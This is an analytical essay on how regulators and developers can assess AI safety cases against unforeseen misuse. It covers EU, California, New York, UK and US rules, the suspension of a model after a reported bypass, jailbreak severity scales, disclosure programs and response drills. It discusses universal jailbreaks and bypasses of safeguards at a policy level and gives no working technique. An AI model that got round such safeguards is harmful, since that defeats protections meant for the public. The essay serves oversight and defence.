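Safety cases are much older than modern AI. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire, and other industries followed after their own disasters. Regulators set a goal and left companies to show how they had met it, which suited technologies that changed faster than detailed rules could.

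The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* quotes the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, which called the Nimrod's safety case "riddled with errors" and said, "It missed the key dangers." MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the review blamed a "culture of paper safety" in which documents replaced real safety work. The Nimrod case is a warning about C1 in particular, because a long and orderly document can still omit a major danger.

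Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence because safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse. Feakins and colleagues, who report this criticism, think it applies to the way AI researchers have used safety cases, not to the method itself. They explain that aviation engineers consider a design safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not merely because the aircraft survived its tests. AI researchers, by contrast, have mostly used safety cases to argue that testers found no serious problem in a finished model.

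Clymer and colleagues' example partly fits that description, because they begin with a model that already has dangerous capabilities and ask whether its safeguards are good enough. But they also call a safety case an ongoing process and require red-teaming for as long as the model is available, so it would be unfair to call their proposal a one-time certificate.

Acting earlier in development could help with unforeseen attacks if it removed a danger altogether. For instance, a developer might leave hazardous biology out of the training data, so that even a perfect jailbreak would reveal less. Clymer and colleagues consider it an open question how well this works, partly because much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses. The approach also protects only against dangers that someone recognised before training.

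There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and say such evidence is hard to obtain, although most practitioners consider safety cases effective. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* likewise says that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Still, writing down the assumption about unlisted pathways as C1 at least gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge. A developer that published only its test results would be making the same assumption without stating it.

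## How regulators can assess claims about unforeseen misuse

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the model, so someone with no stake in the release should check the case. Governments have begun to do this. Their rules mostly start from lists of harms, as developers' safeguards do, but some also require developers to look for harms that aren't listed.

### What current rules require

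The European Union has the broadest rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to things like public health and security. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way.

The code's Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other risks, starting from what could be harmed, such as public health or fundamental rights. Starting there is a better way to find new kinds of misuse than starting from known methods. A developer who began with "public health" might well think of the false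 clinic bookings imagined earlier, but could still decide they were too minor to count as systemic.

The chapter also calls for open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behavior instead of working through a fixed set of requests. When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin. The margin should allow for improvements in the model after testing, for abilities the tests failed to bring out, and for safeguards that attackers get past. But the chapter doesn't say how large the margin should be, so a developer could leave a very small one and still formally comply.

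California's SB 53 is narrower. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain what would make them update it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A risk can be foreseeable even if the developer didn't foresee it, since a court could find that a careful developer would have. Another requirement restricts the definition more. The incident must happen in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, so the definition excludes equally deadly incidents that happen in any other way.

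New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, was later amended to resemble SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. In Britain, AISI has published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. Under these principles, a developer should state what its safeguards must prevent and who might attack them, describe the safeguards, collect evidence, plan further assessments after release, and explain why these steps are enough. The later assessments can cover new attack techniques, but the process still begins with the harms the developer has chosen.

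| Rule | Status | Provision for unlisted risks | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports legal duties that began in August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Search for further risks, open-ended testing, safety margin | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Took effect in January 2026 | Yearly review of the framework, and stated reasons for updating it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
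| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Much like SB 53 | 72 hours |
| AISI's principles | Guidance only | Plan for further assessment after release | None |

Incident reports give less early warning than their short deadlines suggest. Under SB 53, a universal jailbreak that nobody had yet used to hurt anyone would probably not count as an incident. Aviation regulators learn much from near misses, and a regulator concerned with unforeseen attacks would want reports of near misses involving AI too.

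Developers can also satisfy the rules without being safe. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template policy based mainly on the EU chapter and partly on SB 53. An earlier version already included outside assessments, deadlines for incident reports and at least one review a year. METR warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

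### The American framework for testing before release

In the US, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a model that reaches the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the administration had completed the framework by early August. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #79* that the administration had decided not to publish it.

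From what is known, the framework seems likely to miss many unforeseen harms. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. It might never cover a model that was unremarkable at hacking but unusually good at designing biological viruses. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank, had warned about this in June and recommended that the government also consider weapons of mass destruction and AI's ability to speed up AI research. They also recommended covering models that companies use internally and never release.

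The exemption for open models, which anyone can download, is harder to defend. Developers can't recall downloaded copies, so open models need more testing before release, at least when they are capable enough to be dangerous.

Critics have paid more attention to the government's power over releases. The executive order says that it creates no mandatory licensing, and an essay in Just Security argued that it could not lawfully have done so without authority from Congress. But ten days after signing it, the administration used export controls, which rest on existing law, to stop Fable 5. OpenAI then agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now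 dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official said that the government does not approve private companies' releases, but two people familiar with the matter said that it was deciding which organizations could use the newest models.

The framework was still secret in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that this left unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the United States could lose the benefit of testers such as AISI, whose experts have found jailbreaks that developers missed.

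Developers can't train on test questions they haven't seen, so hidden tests are closer to an unforeseen attack than published ones. But keeping the questions secret doesn't justify hiding the threshold, the time limit or the outcome. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that under past export rules for encryption, officials published the key lengths that mattered while keeping their own methods classified. De Mooy accepts review before release in principle, but wants the public to know what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access and why, how a developer can appeal, and what the government will report. If the review period runs out, the developer should be free to release the model unless officials cite a specific legal power to stop it.

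De Mooy also criticizes reviewing one model at a time. Such a review may miss the many risks that come from agents calling on each other, sharing information and using outside tools.

### Acting on a single reported bypass

The government suspended Fable 5 because of one reported bypass. The best argument for acting on so little evidence is that checking takes time, and an attacker who has found the same bypass won't wait. Let *p* be the probability that the bypass gives attackers serious uplift, *D* the expected damage per day if it does, *s* the share of that damage a suspension would prevent, and *C* the cost per day of suspending the model. A suspension is worth its cost when

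*p* × *s* × *D* > *C*.

If *D* is $1 billion and *C* is $20 million (both invented figures), and a suspension would prevent all the damage, any probability above 2% justifies the suspension. If attackers could switch to another model and cause three-quarters of the damage anyway, the probability has to exceed 8%.

These numbers also show why a suspension should be short. If weaker models turn out to succeed at the same tasks, *p* falls sharply and the suspension may no longer be justified. Testing those models can be much quicker than repairing the safeguard.

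The best argument against suspending a model whenever someone bypasses its safeguards is that almost any model would fail that standard. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so a government applying the standard would have had to suspend them all. The standard would also discourage people from looking for bypasses. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite a warning from legal scholars that developers may avoid documenting risks because the records could help someone sue them. The threat of losing a product overnight gives developers another reason to avoid it. Suspensions also harm customers. De Mooy notes that hospitals, banks and universities now depend on a supplier that the government can cut off without published criteria.

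Several critics of the suspension object more to how the government acted than to its power to act. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with public disclosure and court review. That seems right. One credible report can justify restricting a model for a few days, but not an open-ended suspension. Even for the short restriction, officials should have to give written reasons and a date when it ends unless they produce more evidence.

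### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Governments and developers would argue less about such reports if they agreed on how to rate a jailbreak. Software companies already rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. In early July, Anthropic published a draft equivalent, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, described it as a way for companies and governments to discuss these risks. The scale runs from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four axes:

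| Axis | Question | Example of a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Public scanners can already do the same thing |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack? | The attacker needs great skill with language models |
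| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, grading stops at level 0, even if the jailbreak is broad, easy to use and public. The grader may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output dangerous enough by itself, a weakness with no quick fix, and a jailbreak that does more harm when combined with another.

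Capability gain depends on the tools available at the time, as in the earlier Log4Shell example. A jailbreak that led a model to find that flaw would receive level 0 today but would have received a higher level in December 2021, even though the model does the same thing.

Measuring severity this way would have focused the argument over Fable 5. Anthropic's tests on weaker models suggest a capability gain near zero, but officials believed it was high. With a shared scale, both sides might have run those tests first. They could still have disagreed about whether Amazon's researchers had got the most out of the bypass.

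The moving baseline can also hide a growing danger. Suppose five companies release equally capable models in the same month, and each has a jailbreak that unlocks expert help with cyberattacks. None of the jailbreaks gives an attacker more help than the other four, so a grader could give all five level 0. But attackers would be far better off than a month earlier. A regulator could catch this by also comparing each jailbreak with the tools available on a fixed date, such as a year before.

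Adding the scores can also hide how dangerous a jailbreak is. If every axis ran from 0 to 4, a jailbreak that scored 4, 0, 0 and 0 might help an expert build one devastating attack, yet it would have the same total as a minor nuisance that scored 1 on all four axes. The grader can raise the level, which helps, but this also brings back the personal judgment that a scale is supposed to limit.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from two decades of software scoring. CVSS measures how severe a flaw is. Security teams use EPSS to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and SSVC to decide how urgently to respond. Jailbreaks probably also need separate assessments of severity, likelihood of exploitation, and urgency. A severe jailbreak known only to a trusted researcher calls for a quick repair, while a less severe one that thousands of people are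 using might call for a suspension.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it rates a jailbreak's capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The clearest change is that an industry body now backs the idea, rather than one company and its partners. This could reduce the problem Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, where one developer gives a jailbreak its top rating and another barely takes notice. But graders would be rating the products of the Forum's own members, so a common scale still needs independent graders.

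### Rating a harm that is not on the scale

Anthropic's scale works for new techniques in a field that experts already understand, but it would work much less well for a new kind of harm. To score capability gain, a grader needs to know what attackers are trying to do, which tools they already have, and what an expert could achieve. Cybersecurity experts have built up this knowledge over decades, but nobody can list the existing tools for a harm that no one has thought of.

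The false clinic bookings would probably get level 0. Booking an appointment isn't a dangerous cyber task, and anyone can do it without AI. The extra harm comes from doing it thousands of times at almost no cost, which the capability axis was not written to measure. There may also be nothing to rate, because a user who asks for help with a booking has not jailbroken the model.

A more general scale could rate a harm by how many people it could affect, how quickly it could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much the AI system added to it. The clinic bookings would rate as widespread but reversible, since the clinics could cancel them. Such a scale would roughly rate almost any harm, but only after someone had noticed it.

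### Planning for accidents beyond the design

Nuclear regulators have worked on a similar problem for decades. Engineers design a plant to withstand a set of "design-basis" accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe or an earthquake of a given strength. Anything rarer or more severe is "beyond design basis". Regulators once relied on plants' general safety margins to handle many of these events, but now also require specific preparations for them.

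The owner of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had assessed it for tsunamis of about six meters. In March 2011, waves of about 14 meters flooded the plant and disabled its emergency power, and three reactors melted down. In response, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for losing all their usual power and their normal supply of cooling water, whatever the cause. Each plant must still be able to cool its reactor and spent fuel and keep its containment building intact. Plant owners bought portable pumps and generators, and the industry keeps more in two national depots.

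These plans start from what the plant has lost and don't require anyone to predict the cause. An AI regulator could do the same by telling developers to assume that every safeguard has failed and serious misuse has begun in a category nobody listed. The developer would then have to show that it could restrict access within hours, preserve its records, warn the people at risk, and keep essential customers running on an older model. Clymer and colleagues' example safety case already assumes that a universal jailbreak will appear, but not that the harm will be new.

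During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The industry later rewrote its emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before they knew the cause. A chatbot provider could similarly slow down a group of accounts that suddenly started doing the same unusual thing, then investigate.

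Nuclear rules also require a plant to be able to repel the kinds of attackers the rules describe, and leave attacks by enemy states to the government. A similar division of responsibility could work for AI developers. It would be reasonable to hold a company responsible for stopping novices and ordinary criminals, but perhaps not for stopping a foreign intelligence service with unlimited time.

The comparison has limits because a reactor has a few vital functions that engineers can name in advance and the damage starts at a known site, while AI misuse can harm almost anything, usually far from the developer's computers. Nuclear engineers also know much more about how their machines fail. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI, modeled on those for nuclear facilities, with stronger safeguards at each level. It would also place independent examiners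 inside companies. But its levels cover only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so on their own they would provide the equivalent of a design basis without preparations for events beyond it.

### How long a response really takes

A developer that can't prevent every new attack may claim that it can respond before much harm is done. To check this, a regulator needs to know how the developer learns about attacks, and many developers have made it difficult for outsiders to report them. AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific ways to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical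 weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Even the better programs can keep findings from regulators. For weapons of mass destruction, OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to sign agreements that can prevent them from telling a government or another affected developer what they found. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks has no such agreement and lets researchers warn other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the government's action against Fable 5 explains the difference. If they are right, this is some evidence that outside pressure can make programs more open.

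They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, rate them, alert every affected developer, and publish how often each model is jailbroken and how long repairs take. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role for software flaws since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and so has an interest in more outside testing, but anyone can easily check the complaint about missing channels.

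Repair times can mislead, because developers usually count from the day they receive a report. The time that matters is

total exposure = time to notice + time to decide + time to fix.

If attackers use a jailbreak for 60 days before anyone reports it, and the developer then takes one day to decide how to respond and two to fix it, the repair time is three days but the system is exposed for 63. Attacks that nobody has noticed don't appear in the average repair time. A regulator should therefore ask developers to search their records for earlier uses of each reported jailbreak.

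Unannounced drills would give better evidence. Testers could, with the permission of a few senior staff, use a new jailbreak from ordinary accounts and record how long the company takes to notice and stop them. The drill should include the decision to restrict access as well as the technical steps.

### Tests a developer cannot prepare for

Regulators can also test for new harms by secretly choosing misuse categories that are missing from the developer's list and sending undisguised requests for help with them. If the system helps fully with something seriously harmful, the claim to cover new harms is false. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Even if a system blocked all ten secretly chosen categories, up to 26% of similar categories could still get through, by the same calculation used earlier for jailbreak strategies. The test also covers only categories that a regulator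 has thought of, and each can be used only once, because the developer will add it to the list afterwards.

To assess claims about new techniques, a regulator could adapt Holm's method by keeping a sealed copy of the developer's safeguards and testing it on later jailbreaks. The result would come too late to inform the decision to release that model, but it would show how far to trust the developer's next claim.

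The table sets out what a regulator could ask for and how much the answers could establish.

| Developer's claim | Evidence to request | What would refute it | What no test can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards block known attacks | Outsiders' tests of the released product against all public jailbreaks and the developer's own past ones, with false-alarm rates | A public jailbreak that still produces seriously harmful answers | Whether attackers are secretly using jailbreaks that are missing from the collection |
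| The safeguards resist new techniques | Results from a sealed copy tested on later jailbreaks, and the hours spent by skilled, adaptive teams that had never worked with the developer | A universal jailbreak that costs less time or money than the threat model assumes attackers have | Whether another attacker would find a way through sooner |
| The safeguards cover new harms | A record of how the developer searched for harms and why it dismissed some, tests on secretly chosen categories, and the share of detected misuse that was on no list | Full help with a serious harm outside the list, or such misuse in the developer's own records | Whether there are serious harms that nobody has thought of |
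| The developer can respond in time | Unannounced drills, exposure times counted from first use, and the name of the person who can withdraw the model | A drill or real attack in which the response took longer than the harm would have | How long undetected attacks have been running, and how quickly the next new harm will do its damage |
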